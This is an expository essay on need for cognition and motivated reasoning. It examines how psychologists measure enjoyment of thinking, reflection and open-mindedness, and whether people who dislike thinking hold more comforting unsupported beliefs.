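# Motivated reasoning and the need for cognition: why some people prefer comforting beliefs to reflective thought

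## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Need for cognition is a personality trait, the degree to which a person tends to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. The American psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty gave the term its present meaning in 1982. Motivated reasoning is a process that anybody can fall into, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion makes that conclusion more likely. Folk psychology links the two in the familiar idea that people who dislike thinking believe comforting things that the evidence does not support. Some of this may well be true, but the idea combines several claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

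### A patient waiting for a scan result

Boele, Rudkin and colleagues (2023), in *The experience of interval scans*, interviewed twelve people in Britain with high-grade brain tumours. These patients have an MRI scan every few months and then typically wait one to two weeks to hear whether the tumour has grown. One of them, whom the researchers call David, is in his early forties and was diagnosed about a year ago. When his girlfriend says the result will probably be dreadful, he stops her, because he would "rather not even think about it".

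We can't tell from what David said whether he is low in need for cognition. The trait is a tendency across many situations, and psychologists measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems" describe them (UBC Sauder, *Need for Cognition (NFC)*). A man could strongly agree with that statement and still refuse to discuss his scan. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his own genome sequenced on the condition that the results left out one gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025), which describes Watson's decision, pools data on more than 560,000 people, about three in ten of whom avoided medical information or were likely to. The estimate was 24% for diabetes and 40% for Huntington's disease, which is incurable. The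 comparison is rough because different people took part in the different studies, but avoidance seems to depend on what people stand to learn as well as on what sort of people they are.

David also does not hold an unsupported belief, meaning a belief about the world that the available evidence does not support. He told the interviewer that he tries not to expect anything, which is defensible for someone who has not seen the scan.

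Ben, another of the twelve, has lived with his tumour for about seven years. While he waits, he reasons that if the news were bad, the hospital might have called him earlier. Unlike David, he is thinking about the news, and he reaches a comforting conclusion. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, a review of how people respond to uncertainty, lists both responses, keeping busy and dwelling on the chance that the cancer is benign, as ways for a cancer patient to cope. Ben's reasoning is motivated if his hope for good news made him more likely to reach his conclusion. Because he hopes to feel better about what may happen, the narrower term is wishful thinking. Whether his belief is unsupported is a separate question. If the hospital's doctors really do phone early with bad news, their silence is evidence for his belief.

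Unsupported beliefs can also be distressing. Sophie, a third patient, is usually a little blurry in the mornings. On the morning after a scan, she notices the same blurriness and thinks her tumour must be growing.

### What Kunda proposed

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the classic account of how wishes affect reasoning, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

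Researchers create accuracy goals by giving participants more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Participants then rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Their judgments don't always improve, though, because someone who wants to be right may not have a better method.

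Kunda argues that directional goals work through memory. A person who wants to believe something searches for facts and rules that favour it, sometimes combines them into a new theory, and ends up with a case that seems able to persuade a neutral observer. The person doesn't realise that a different wish would have led them to retrieve different facts and perhaps justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. On her account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a seemingly reasonable case for it, and otherwise they accept the unwelcome one.

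Her evidence for the limit includes an experiment with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong on extraverts and introverts. They led some participants to think that extraversion was an advantage in life and others to think that introversion was. Both groups shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the favoured trait, but their memories limited the shift, and the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

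In an earlier study, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such gap. The comparison with men helps answer the standard objection to this research, that people may reject unwelcome news because it conflicts with what they already had reason to believe. For example, students who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency rated the test as less accurate than other students did, but a healthy twenty-year-old has some grounds for doubting such a test. In the caffeine study, men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as women, so prior beliefs alone should have produced the gap in both sexes. Distinguishing wishful thinking from ordinary updating is hard enough to require experiments designed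 for that purpose.

Kunda acknowledged that most of the evidence for a biased search of memory was indirect. She also allowed that people's wishes might affect only which question they ask themselves. Even with no wish involved, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. If Ben asks himself "is my scan clear?", the ordinary habit of looking for confirming instances may be enough to make him search for evidence that it is.

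This doesn't fit well with the popular claim that some people prefer comforting beliefs to reflective thought. If people have to justify a comfortable conclusion, they have to think about it. Kunda also suggested that when people want to reach a particular conclusion, a strong wish to be accurate may often make their bias worse, because more thorough thinkers find more justifications. She wrote in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this.

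### Ability, liking and caring

"Dislikes thinking" can mean that a person is bad at it, that she finds it tedious, or that she doesn't much care whether her beliefs are true. People often have one of these traits without the others. An accountant may reason flawlessly all day and be glad to stop. A man who spends every evening trying to work out who built the pyramids clearly enjoys thinking, but he may be bad at weighing evidence. Someone who finds statistics tedious may still care enough about a vaccine's safety to ask a doctor and accept the answer, which gives her a well-supported belief with almost no mental effort.

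Need for cognition refers only to how much a person enjoys thinking. Believing that beliefs should rest on logic and evidence is a separate trait called valuing rationality, which a person can have without enjoying thinking. Both are thinking dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how people use their minds, as distinct from their cognitive ability.

Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, tested whether analytic ability does much to reduce unfounded beliefs in people who don't value being rational. They had 343 Americans solve short problems whose obvious answer is wrong, say how important it was to them to be sceptical of claims without evidence, and rate their belief in things like astrology and reincarnation on a seven-point scale. Among people who valued rationality strongly, paranormal belief was 0.72 points lower for each standard deviation increase in problem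 scores. The difference was only 0.16 points among people who valued it weakly, too small to distinguish from zero.

Belief in conspiracy theories followed the same pattern, but when the researchers repeated the study with 322 other people, only the paranormal result replicated. The second study also tested vocabulary and numeracy (the ability to understand and reason with numbers), and these general abilities accounted for the pattern better than the habit of checking one's first answer did. In the first study, the people most inclined to see the world as full of conspiracies were, oddly, those who valued rationality and did badly on the problems. Ståhl and van Prooijen suggest that such people may be searching for the truth without the skills to find it. That is a guess, and they did not measure this inclination in their second study, but the result is a reason not to assume that people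 who care about evidence will believe sensible things.

### Problems and oneself

David avoids a thought about himself, which is also different from what need for cognition measures. Pilarska (2016), in *Contributions of Cognitive-Motivational Factors to the Sense of Identity*, points out that need for cognition isn't about thinking on any particular subject, whereas self-reflection is thinking about the self. She gave 544 Polish students a need for cognition questionnaire and a second one with items such as "I love exploring my 'inner' self". The two sets of scores were positively but loosely correlated (.34), and many students who liked hard problems had no special interest in looking inward.

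Psychologists also distinguish self-reflection motivated by curiosity from rumination, which is motivated by anxiety. In the week before a scan result, a patient who thinks about himself will mostly ruminate. If he avoids doing so, that is weak evidence about whether he would enjoy working on a chess problem.

### What a correlation is

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they rise together exactly, at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 12% for Pilarska's .34. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 61 of every 100 students in the upper half on need for cognition will also be in the upper half on self-reflection, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation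 of .20, the figure is about 56. Correlations of this size describe groups and are a poor basis for guessing about any one person.

A correlation also does not show what causes what. Suppose that people with less need for cognition believe more in astrology. They may believe in it because they don't check whether their horoscopes come true. Or the belief may reduce their need for cognition, because people who think the stars have settled matters see less point in working things out. Or neither may affect the other, and schooling may both give people a taste for thinking and make them less likely to believe in astrology. All three explanations would produce the same correlation. Researchers can adjust for schooling if they have measured it, but not for factors they haven't measured. A stronger remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns people to treatment, so that the groups differ at the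 outset only by chance. Ståhl and van Prooijen say that their own studies, which only measured people as they were, cannot settle cause and effect.

### Four claims in one

With these distinctions in hand, the popular claim splits into four:

1. People differ stably in how much they like thinking.
2. Those who like it less hold more unsupported beliefs.
3. Comfort changes what people believe.
4. Comfort sways those who dislike thinking more than it sways others.

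The first claim, about stability, is that people keep their places relative to one another. *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* cites two studies in which young people answered need for cognition questionnaires twice. The correlation between the two occasions was .56 for children of about eight, tested a year apart, and .59 for adolescents of about sixteen, tested two and a half years apart. At .59, roughly 70 of every 100 people in the upper half would still be there the second time. *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition* (2018) followed 5,746 adults from 2008 to 2014 and reports only small changes in the level of the trait, with younger people more likely to rise and older people more likely to fall. These results support the first claim reasonably well, provided that "stably" allows for some change over time.

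The second claim is only about correlation. *Everyday Consequences of Analytic Thinking*, a review, reports that people more willing to override a gut feeling by reasoning are more sceptical of paranormal and conspiratorial ideas. This lends the claim some support, but being willing to override a gut feeling is not quite the same as enjoying thinking. The third claim is about cause and concerns people in general. It needs the kind of evidence provided by Kunda's study of caffeine drinkers.

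Only the fourth claim connects need for cognition to comforting beliefs, and it does not follow from the other three. In a hypothetical study with invented numbers, a hospital never phones anyone early and tells its patients so. Researchers ask 200 patients, half of whom enjoy thinking and half of whom dislike it, whether the lack of a call means that a scan is clear. Each patient considers a stranger's scan and then, on another day, their own. In this example, the only thing that changes between the two days is how much they want the answer to be yes.

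| Patients who believe that no call means a clear scan | A stranger's scan | Their own scan | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who enjoy thinking | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 100 who dislike thinking | 40 | 55 | 15 |

Here the people who dislike thinking hold the unsupported belief more often, whether or not the scan is their own. Comfort also has an effect, but it is the same size in both groups, since 15 more people in each hold the belief when the scan is their own. The 20-person gap between the groups exists even when nobody has anything to gain from the belief, so it most likely comes from not having thought about what the hospital said. Anyone who looked only at the column for people's own scans would wrongly conclude that those who dislike thinking hold the belief more often because it comforts them.

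For the fourth claim to hold, the second row would have to rise faster than the first, say from 40 to 70. A researcher should decide beforehand whether "faster" refers to the absolute or the proportional increase. In the current table, belief grew by three quarters in the first group and by only three eighths in the second, so in proportional terms comfort swayed the keen thinkers more. The first row could also rise faster in absolute terms, say from 20 to 45, if people who enjoy thinking are also better at finding reasons why the hospital's silence might be good news.

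## Measuring how much a person enjoys thinking

The hypothetical hospital study divided its patients into people who enjoy thinking and people who dislike it. To do this with real people, researchers nearly always use a questionnaire called the Need for Cognition Scale, so most of what psychologists know about the trait is really about scores on that scale.

### From a need to a liking

The phrase "need for cognition" is older than the scale. In 1955 the psychologists Cohen, Stotland and Wolfe used it for a need to organise one's experience into a meaningful whole. They thought a person whose need went unmet would feel tense and deprived, rather like someone who is hungry, and would work to make sense of the situation. Later studies with Cohen's measures suggested that high scorers mainly disliked ambiguity and would accept a rule of thumb or an expert's word if it made things clear, so they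 might be glad to stop thinking.

When Cacioppo and Petty adopted the phrase in 1982, they dropped the idea of deprivation and used "need" to mean only a tendency. They wanted to measure whether people find thinking rewarding in itself. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements, tested them on university faculty and assembly-line workers, whom they expected to differ, and kept the 34 that distinguished the two groups.

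This was a sensible start, but professors and assembly-line workers also differ in schooling, income and the kind of work they do. Cacioppo and Petty could have kept a statement only because educated people agree with it more. Scores on a later version of the scale correlate .30 with education, and it is hard to say how much of that comes from the trait and how much from how they picked the statements.

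In 1984 John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Chuan Feng Kao cut the Need for Cognition Scale to 18 statements. Most researchers now use this version, and UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, recommends it over the long one. Scores on the two correlate at .95, partly because the long form contains all 18 statements of the short one. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues later made a six-statement form. They chose the statements using answers from 821 Americans and 476 Britons, and tested them on another 299 Britons. Scores on the six statements correlated with scores on all 18 at .96 in the American sample and .93 in the British one, or .85 and .77 after correcting for the overlap. The six-statement form is less precise, but it takes about 43 seconds on average instead of 115.

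### Scoring an answer sheet

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of them) to 5 (extremely characteristic). Agreeing with some of the statements means that one dislikes thinking, so researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 6. An invented respondent, Marta, might answer four of the statements like this:

| Statement | Marta's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
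| "I prefer complex to simple problems" | 4 | 4 |
| "Thinking is not my idea of fun" | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| She tries to stay out of situations that may call for deep thought | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| She would pick a hard, important intellectual task over a fairly important one that takes little thought | 3 | 3 |

Marta scores 15 out of 20, an average of 3.75 per statement. If she kept that average across all 18 statements, she would score about 67 out of 90.

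Marta seems only slightly keener on thinking than average. The averages that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues report for each statement add up to about 64.5 for the Americans and 61.5 for the Britons. Someone who chose the middle answer throughout would score 54, so most people seem to describe themselves as liking thought more than not. This matters for the popular claim about people who dislike thinking, because a person who scores 60 is below the American average even though her answers lean towards enjoying thought. When a study finds that people "low in need for cognition" believe more in horoscopes, "low" usually means lower than the other participants, and many of those people may like thinking well enough.

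### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

If the score reflects more than what people like to say about themselves, it should predict what they do. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris tested this with persuasive messages, some built on strong arguments and some on weak ones. People who think about a message should find strong arguments more persuasive, while people who barely think about it should respond to both kinds in much the same way. As expected, the quality of the arguments made more difference to people with high scores.

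In 2016, a large replication project called Many Labs 3 repeated this classic experiment with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but their need for cognition did not reliably affect how large that difference was. Petty and Cacioppo criticized the procedure, partly because the project had used an earlier six-statement version of the scale that was noticeably less reliable than the 18-statement one. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then ran a revised version of the experiment and reproduced the original result.

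Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried the revised version in nine places with 1,219 participants. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller than Luttrell's team had found and accounted for about 2% of the variation in how persuaded people were. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one that had failed. An effect of that size should have been easy to detect among the 2,365 people in the failed test, so either the first procedure weakened it or the true effect is smaller still. People who enjoy thinking probably pay more attention to the quality of an argument, but the difference is slight.

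### Paying to avoid a harder task

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured people's attitude to thinking by how much money they would give up to avoid a harder mental task, rather than by asking them about it. Psychologists call this effort discounting. The study tested 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88. Everyone first practised the n-back, a memory game in which letters appear one at a time and the player says whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. The 1-back only requires remembering the previous letter, while the 4-back requires keeping four letters in mind and updating them every few seconds. Participants rated the 4-back as far more demanding and frustrating.

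The researchers then offered a choice between playing the 4-back again for $2 and playing the 1-back again for $1. If a participant chose the 1-back, the next offer for it was 50 cents; if she chose the 4-back, it was $1.50. Each further choice moved the offer by half as much as the one before, and after six choices the researchers had a good estimate of the offer at which she had no preference between the games. They had participants replay one of their choices, picked at random, and paid them for it. They also told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score, so that fear of failure would be less of a reason to choose the easy game.

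On average, the younger adults were as happy with 98 cents for the 1-back as with $2 for the 4-back, so they gave up $1.02 to avoid the harder game. The older adults gave up $1.60. Individuals ranged from those who always took the easy game to those who always took the hard one, and people with a higher need for cognition tended to give up less. The correlation was about .32, but with only 50 participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from .05 to .55.

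*Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later* reports almost the same correlation, .31, from 72 people who chose whether to type words backwards for up to $20. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* found that people also discount money when earning it means making out speech through noise, so the dislike of effort is not limited to memory games. The largest body of data shows a weaker link with the trait. In *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023) combined several studies from two laboratories and found a correlation of .17.

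Unreliable choices probably don't explain the low figure, since the results of 27 people who did the effort discounting task more than once correlated at about .80. Mækelæ and colleagues also used a second task, in which participants repeatedly chose between two coloured balls. Participants weren't told that one ball made them switch between two sets of rules on nine trials out of ten, and the other on only one in ten. On average, people drifted towards the easier ball, but neither their need for cognition nor their effort discounting predicted how strongly they did so. This task has poor reliability (.54 from one session to the next), and some participants may never have noticed the difference between the balls. Still, the results give little reason to think that people have one general willingness to make a mental effort that shows up in every task.

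### Cost or reward

Why would one person give up a dollar to avoid a task that another person takes on happily? The same mental work may cost the first person more, in strain or frustration, or it may reward the second person more. The choices in the experiment reveal only the balance:

money given up = extra strain of the harder game − extra enjoyment of it

Suppose we could measure both the strain and the enjoyment of thinking in dollars. Someone who gives up $1 to avoid a mental task might feel $1 of strain and no enjoyment, or $1.50 of strain and 50 cents of enjoyment. Either way, they would make the same choices.

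In the pooled data, people who were better at the n-back gave up less to avoid its harder levels (.19), presumably because they found those levels easier. Need for cognition is distinct from this skill. The two were practically unrelated (.04), and need for cognition still predicted people's choices after Mækelæ and colleagues controlled for skill at the n-back.

There is also some evidence that high scorers find effort rewarding. Westbrook and colleagues never let anyone choose the harder game for less money, so even the keenest participants could show only that they didn't mind the effort, not that they liked it. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023) reports that people who score higher tend to favour more demanding levels. This preference is hard to explain if they merely mind effort less, although boredom with the easy levels might contribute.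 The typing study points weakly in the same direction. If each bit of effort only bothered low scorers more, the gap between them and the high scorers should have widened when the task rose from 25 words to 100. The researchers detected no such widening (.07), but with 72 participants they could easily have missed a modest one. If reward is a large part of the difference, it might be possible to train people to like effort.

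The amount of money people give up to avoid mental effort depends on how much the task pays. In a second experiment, Westbrook and colleagues found that people gave up 40 cents to avoid the 3-back when it paid $1, and $1.93 when it paid $5, although the work was the same. The dollar figures are therefore useful for little besides comparing people who faced the same offers.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

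In a series of experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people who enjoy thinking are also more likely to check somebody else's answer. They gave 1,372 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. When participants consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time.

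When the three experiments were pooled, people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers. The odds ratio was 0.46 for each standard deviation, so if a typical participant's odds of adopting a wrong answer were four to one, the odds for someone a standard deviation higher would be a little under two to one. There are reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong effect. In each of the first two experiments, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot once they had consulted it. In the first, high scorers solved more of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, but they also consulted it less. The pooled analysis compared people who adopted the wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the problem, which takes ability as well as willingness to think. Trust in AI predicted people's behaviour more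 strongly than need for cognition did.

### Openness, education and intelligence

In the last British sample studied by Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues, openness to new experience had the strongest correlation with need for cognition of the traits they compared, at .45. Some of this correlation comes from overlap in the questions. The openness questionnaire had people place themselves on a line from "very unreflective" to "very reflective", which is close to asking whether they like to think. Another questionnaire, for a trait called typical intellectual engagement, even includes the statement that thinking is not one's idea of fun. Scores on it correlate .78 with need for cognition, and some psychologists suspect that the two traits are the same.

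People with high scores also tend to be more interested in politics (.27) and museums (.25). They are no more likely to be on the political left than on the right (−.05), at least in this sample of 299 Britons, so the trait probably explains little about why people on one side hold a particular unsupported belief.

Need for cognition correlates positively with intelligence, but the correlation is usually modest and depends on the test. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, its correlation with a two-minute reasoning test was no higher than .18. A low correlation is roughly what one would hope for, because the questionnaire is meant to measure how much people like thinking. A correlation of .80 would mean that it was mostly measuring intelligence.

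The correlation of .59 between adolescents' scores two and a half years apart probably understates how stable their relative standing on the trait is. Every questionnaire contains some random error, from a careless answer or a bad morning, which makes two sets of scores agree less than the underlying traits do. The reliability of the Need for Cognition Scale is generally between .80 and .90. If it was .85 on both occasions, the trait itself would have correlated at about .69 (.59 divided by .85), which still leaves room for a good deal of change while people are growing up.

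### The wish for a firm answer

Need for cognition is easy to confuse with need for closure, partly because research papers often abbreviate both to NFC. Need for closure is the wish for a firm answer and an end to ambiguity. The American psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, who developed the main questionnaire for it in the 1990s, said that people who have a lot of it seize on an early answer and then freeze, holding on to it when new information arrives. One statement on the questionnaire is "I do not like situations that are uncertain." The need that Cohen, Stotland and Wolfe had in mind in 1955 seems to have been closer to need for closure than to what Cacioppo and Petty later measured.

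A person can enjoy working on a problem and also badly want to have it settled, so need for closure is not the opposite of need for cognition. Shaw and Nave gave questionnaires for both in their first experiment, and the correlation between them was no stronger than .19 in either direction. People with a higher need for closure were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers, which fits the idea of seizing. The evidence for this link was fairly weak, and Shaw and Nave did not use the closure questionnaire again.

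Need for closure also differs from a directional goal. A cancer patient who can't stand uncertainty might phone the hospital for her result even if she expects the worst, because any answer would be better than none. A patient who wants to hear that the tumour has not grown might prefer not to ask. But the two wishes can lead to the same belief. When Ben concluded that the hospital would have called him early with bad news, he got an answer that was also comforting. Horoscopes and conspiracy theories often provide definite answers too, so if people who dislike thinking believe in them more, comfort is only one possible reason.

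### Flattery, yes-saying and bad thinking

The scale relies on people's descriptions of themselves, so they can flatter themselves. Many people would like to be seen as enjoying complex problems. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues measured this habit of self-flattery in 221 Americans with a questionnaire. It contained statements that are too good to be true of most people, such as always being a good listener. People who claimed more of these virtues also tended to report a higher need for cognition (a correlation of .23).

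This could create a false link between the trait and unsupported beliefs, because someone keen to make a good impression may exaggerate her love of thinking and keep quiet about her faith in astrology. But if the wish to impress were related as strongly to denying such beliefs as it is to need for cognition, it would produce a false correlation of only about −.05 (.23 times −.23).

Some respondents agree with almost anything, and how this affects their score depends on which form they take. Nine of the 18 statements in the full scale are reverse-scored, so a person who answers 5 to everything gets 54 points. This is exactly the midpoint, but it is about ten points below the American average, so the person looks uninterested in thinking. Only two of the six statements in the shortest form are reverse-scored, so the same person would get 22 points out of 30, almost exactly the American average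 for those statements. If people who agree with everything also do so on a questionnaire about the paranormal, the 18-statement form will make it seem that people who dislike thinking believe more in ghosts.

Even when people answer honestly and carefully, their need for cognition scores are only a weak sign of how well they think. A man who spends every evening trying to work out who built the pyramids can truthfully give himself 90 points out of 90, whatever he concludes. In the last British sample, the score's correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test was .26, which means that about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on need for cognition would also be in the upper half on the test. Mækelæ and colleagues found a correlation of .18 with a longer set of reasoning problems.

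## Measuring whether a person reflects and weighs evidence

A person who enjoys thinking can still accept the first answer that occurs to her, or use her thinking to collect reasons why she was right. Neither habit would lower her score on the Need for Cognition Scale. Whether she believes in horoscopes may depend less on how much she enjoys thinking than on whether she compares them with what happened and would give them up if they failed. Psychologists measure these habits separately from the enjoyment of thinking.

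### The bat and the ball

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + $1.00, so 2x + $1.00 = $1.10 and x = $0.05. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Shane Frederick, an American decision researcher, published this problem in 2005 with two similar ones as the Cognitive Reflection Test. A person's score is the number of problems she solves. Frederick reasoned that the wrong answer tempts nearly everyone, so the people who get the problem right are mostly those who stop to check. Checking this one only requires adding two prices, yet about a third of the roughly 3,400 people he tested, most of them students, solved none of the three problems, and only about one in six solved them all. Unlike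 with a questionnaire, nobody can score well by describing herself flatteringly.

According to *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, Frederick designed the test to measure the "ability or disposition" to override a wrong first answer, but the score doesn't separate the two. Someone may distrust the answer of 10 cents but not know how to find the right one. Someone else may be so good with numbers that she sees 5 cents immediately and has no wrong answer to override. The test therefore partly measures numeracy. When people with high scores are sceptical of ghosts, the reason may be their general ability rather than a habit of checking, as Ståhl and van Prooijen found in their second study.

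One remedy is to use problems that need hardly any arithmetic, like those in a newer set called the CRT-2. For example, if you are running a race and overtake the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second.

Another fault is that many people have seen the original problems before. The bat-and-ball problem appears in bestselling books, and paid survey takers may see it repeatedly online, so researchers often change the wording. In one of Frederick's problems, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, so it covered half the lake on day 47. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* used a version about tea that doubles in concentration every hour and is ready after six. It reaches half its final concentration after five hours, not three. Rewording won't fool anyone who remembers the trick, but familiarity may affect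 the test less than one would expect. In 2018 the psychologists Michał Białek and Gordon Pennycook examined data from about 2,500 people and found that having seen the problems before did not noticeably weaken the test's correlations with other measures.

A short test is also imprecise, because one careless slip can change the score a lot. The five problems in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* had a reliability of only .57. With that reliability, a true correlation of .40 between reflection and a perfectly measured belief would show up as about .30. A weak correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test is therefore poor evidence that reflection doesn't matter.

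### Being willing to change one's mind

Accepting evidence against a long-held belief is harder than correcting an answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and a person who checks her arithmetic may not be willing to do it. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to change the view when the evidence warrants it. The American psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West created a questionnaire to measure it in the 1990s.

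In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review 25 years of their work on actively open-minded thinking and offer a 13-statement version of the questionnaire used to measure it. Such questionnaires cover people's willingness to consider other opinions and contrary evidence, and to put off a conclusion, which is close to the opposite of need for closure. In the version in *Cognitive styles and psi*, agreeing that "Willingness to be convinced by opposing arguments is a sign of good character" raises a person's score, while agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it.

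Most people give fairly open-minded answers. The participants in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* averaged 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, and someone a standard deviation below that average would still have scored 3.80, well above the midpoint. As with need for cognition, people who are "low" in actively open-minded thinking may only be less enthusiastic about it than others.

The biggest worry about using these questionnaires to study comforting beliefs is that people who reason in a biased way often don't know it. On Kunda's account, someone who has talked herself into a welcome conclusion thinks she followed the evidence. She could honestly disagree with the statement "It is OK to ignore evidence against your established beliefs" and get a high score. The questionnaire identifies people who openly put their beliefs above evidence but may miss many who do so without noticing.

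Some statements also don't work well. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2025) gave a version of the questionnaire to people in the United States and Switzerland and found reliabilities of .70 and .62. In both countries, people who agreed that experts are willing to admit when they are uncertain or don't know the answer tended to give less open-minded answers to the other statements. Perhaps they thought the statement was about how experts behave rather than how people ought to think. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, shortened the questionnaire and separated people's attitudes to knowledge from their attitudes to other people. This seems wise, because someone can tolerate other people's opinions and still be bad at revising her own.

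Stanovich and Toplak warn that a statement can "contaminate" a questionnaire if it overlaps with what the researcher wants to predict. For example, religious people may take the word "beliefs" to mean their faith. If they then say that they would keep their beliefs whatever the evidence, the questionnaire has partly measured how religious they are, and its correlation with religious belief will be too high. This danger grows as researchers use the questionnaires to study topics such as ideology and fake news.

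### Trusting one's gut

The American psychologist Seymour Epstein and his colleagues thought that a person could be fond of both intuitive and analytical thinking, or of neither, so their Rational-Experiential Inventory scores the two separately instead of placing people on a single scale from intuitive to analytical. The common 40-statement version, which *Mind over matter?* describes, has 20 statements about logical analysis and 20 about intuition, such as "I trust my initial feelings about people". Researchers can also divide each half into ability and engagement, as Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) did in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, to distinguish people who consider themselves good at analysis from people who like doing it.

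The analytical half adds little to the last section. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* describes it as an adapted Need for Cognition Scale and treats the two as equivalent. The intuitive half is more useful here, because trusting intuition is not just disliking thought. In a study that gave 399 Americans similar questionnaires, enjoying effortful thought and trusting intuition correlated at −.23. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 43% of people who score in the upper half on enjoying thought also score in the upper half on trusting intuition. A nurse might enjoy difficult diagnoses and still act on a feeling that something is wrong with a patient.

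These scores measure how much people rely on intuition, but not whether they are right to do so. An experienced nurse's hunch about a patient deserves more trust than her hunch about a lottery number, but a nurse who trusts both kinds of hunch will get the same score whether or not she is experienced.

### Thinking about oneself

The Rumination–Reflection Questionnaire, published by the psychologists Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell in 1999, uses "reflection" in another sense, to mean curiosity about oneself. It has 12 statements about this curiosity, including the one about loving to explore one's "inner" self that Pilarska's students rated, and 12 about going over one's past behaviour and being unable to stop. Trapnell and Campbell wanted to explain why people who pay a lot of attention to themselves seem both to know themselves better and to be more distressed. They found that distress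 was associated mainly with rumination, and people's curiosity about themselves mainly with openness to experience.

This questionnaire measures what people think about, while the Cognitive Reflection Test and the open-mindedness scales measure how they think. A man who finds his own feelings fascinating may still accept the first explanation of them that occurs to him. If a cancer patient is waiting for a scan result, the questionnaire could help show whether he is inclined to brood, but not whether he would weigh the evidence fairly.

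### From fifteen questionnaires to four dispositions

With so many overlapping questionnaires, it is hard to know whether two studies of "analytic thinkers" have studied the same trait. Christie Newton, Justin Feeney and Gordon Pennycook tried to tidy up the field in 2023. They collected 265 statements from 15 questionnaires and gave 774 people a random selection of them, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test. They kept only the statements that correlated with the test at .21 or more, which left 50. In five more studies, with 1,196 people, they looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and ended up with 24 statements that measure four dispositions:

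- Actively open-minded thinking. People score higher if they disagree with statements such as "Whether something feels true is more important than evidence".
- Close-minded thinking, or seeing truth in black and white. One of the statements is "Truth is never relative".
- Preference for intuitive thinking, for example "I believe in trusting my hunches".
- Preference for effortful thinking. People score higher if they disagree with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of an enjoyable activity".

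The preference for effortful thinking scale only partly matches need for cognition. Three of its six statements are about how well people think they reason, and the other three are about enjoying or avoiding thought. Choosing statements by their correlation with scores on a set of puzzles probably favoured the ones about ability.

Newton and colleagues then measured the four dispositions and various beliefs and feelings in a new group of Americans. The table gives the correlations for 399 of them. For one row, participants rated how profound they found meaningless sentences made of buzzwords.

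| | Actively open-minded | Close-minded | Intuitive | Effortful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.49 | .25 | .25 | −.15 |
| Paranormal belief | −.36 | −.01 | .37 | −.14 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −.48 | .18 | .37 | −.25 |
| Finding nonsense profound | −.33 | .09 | .27 | −.12 |
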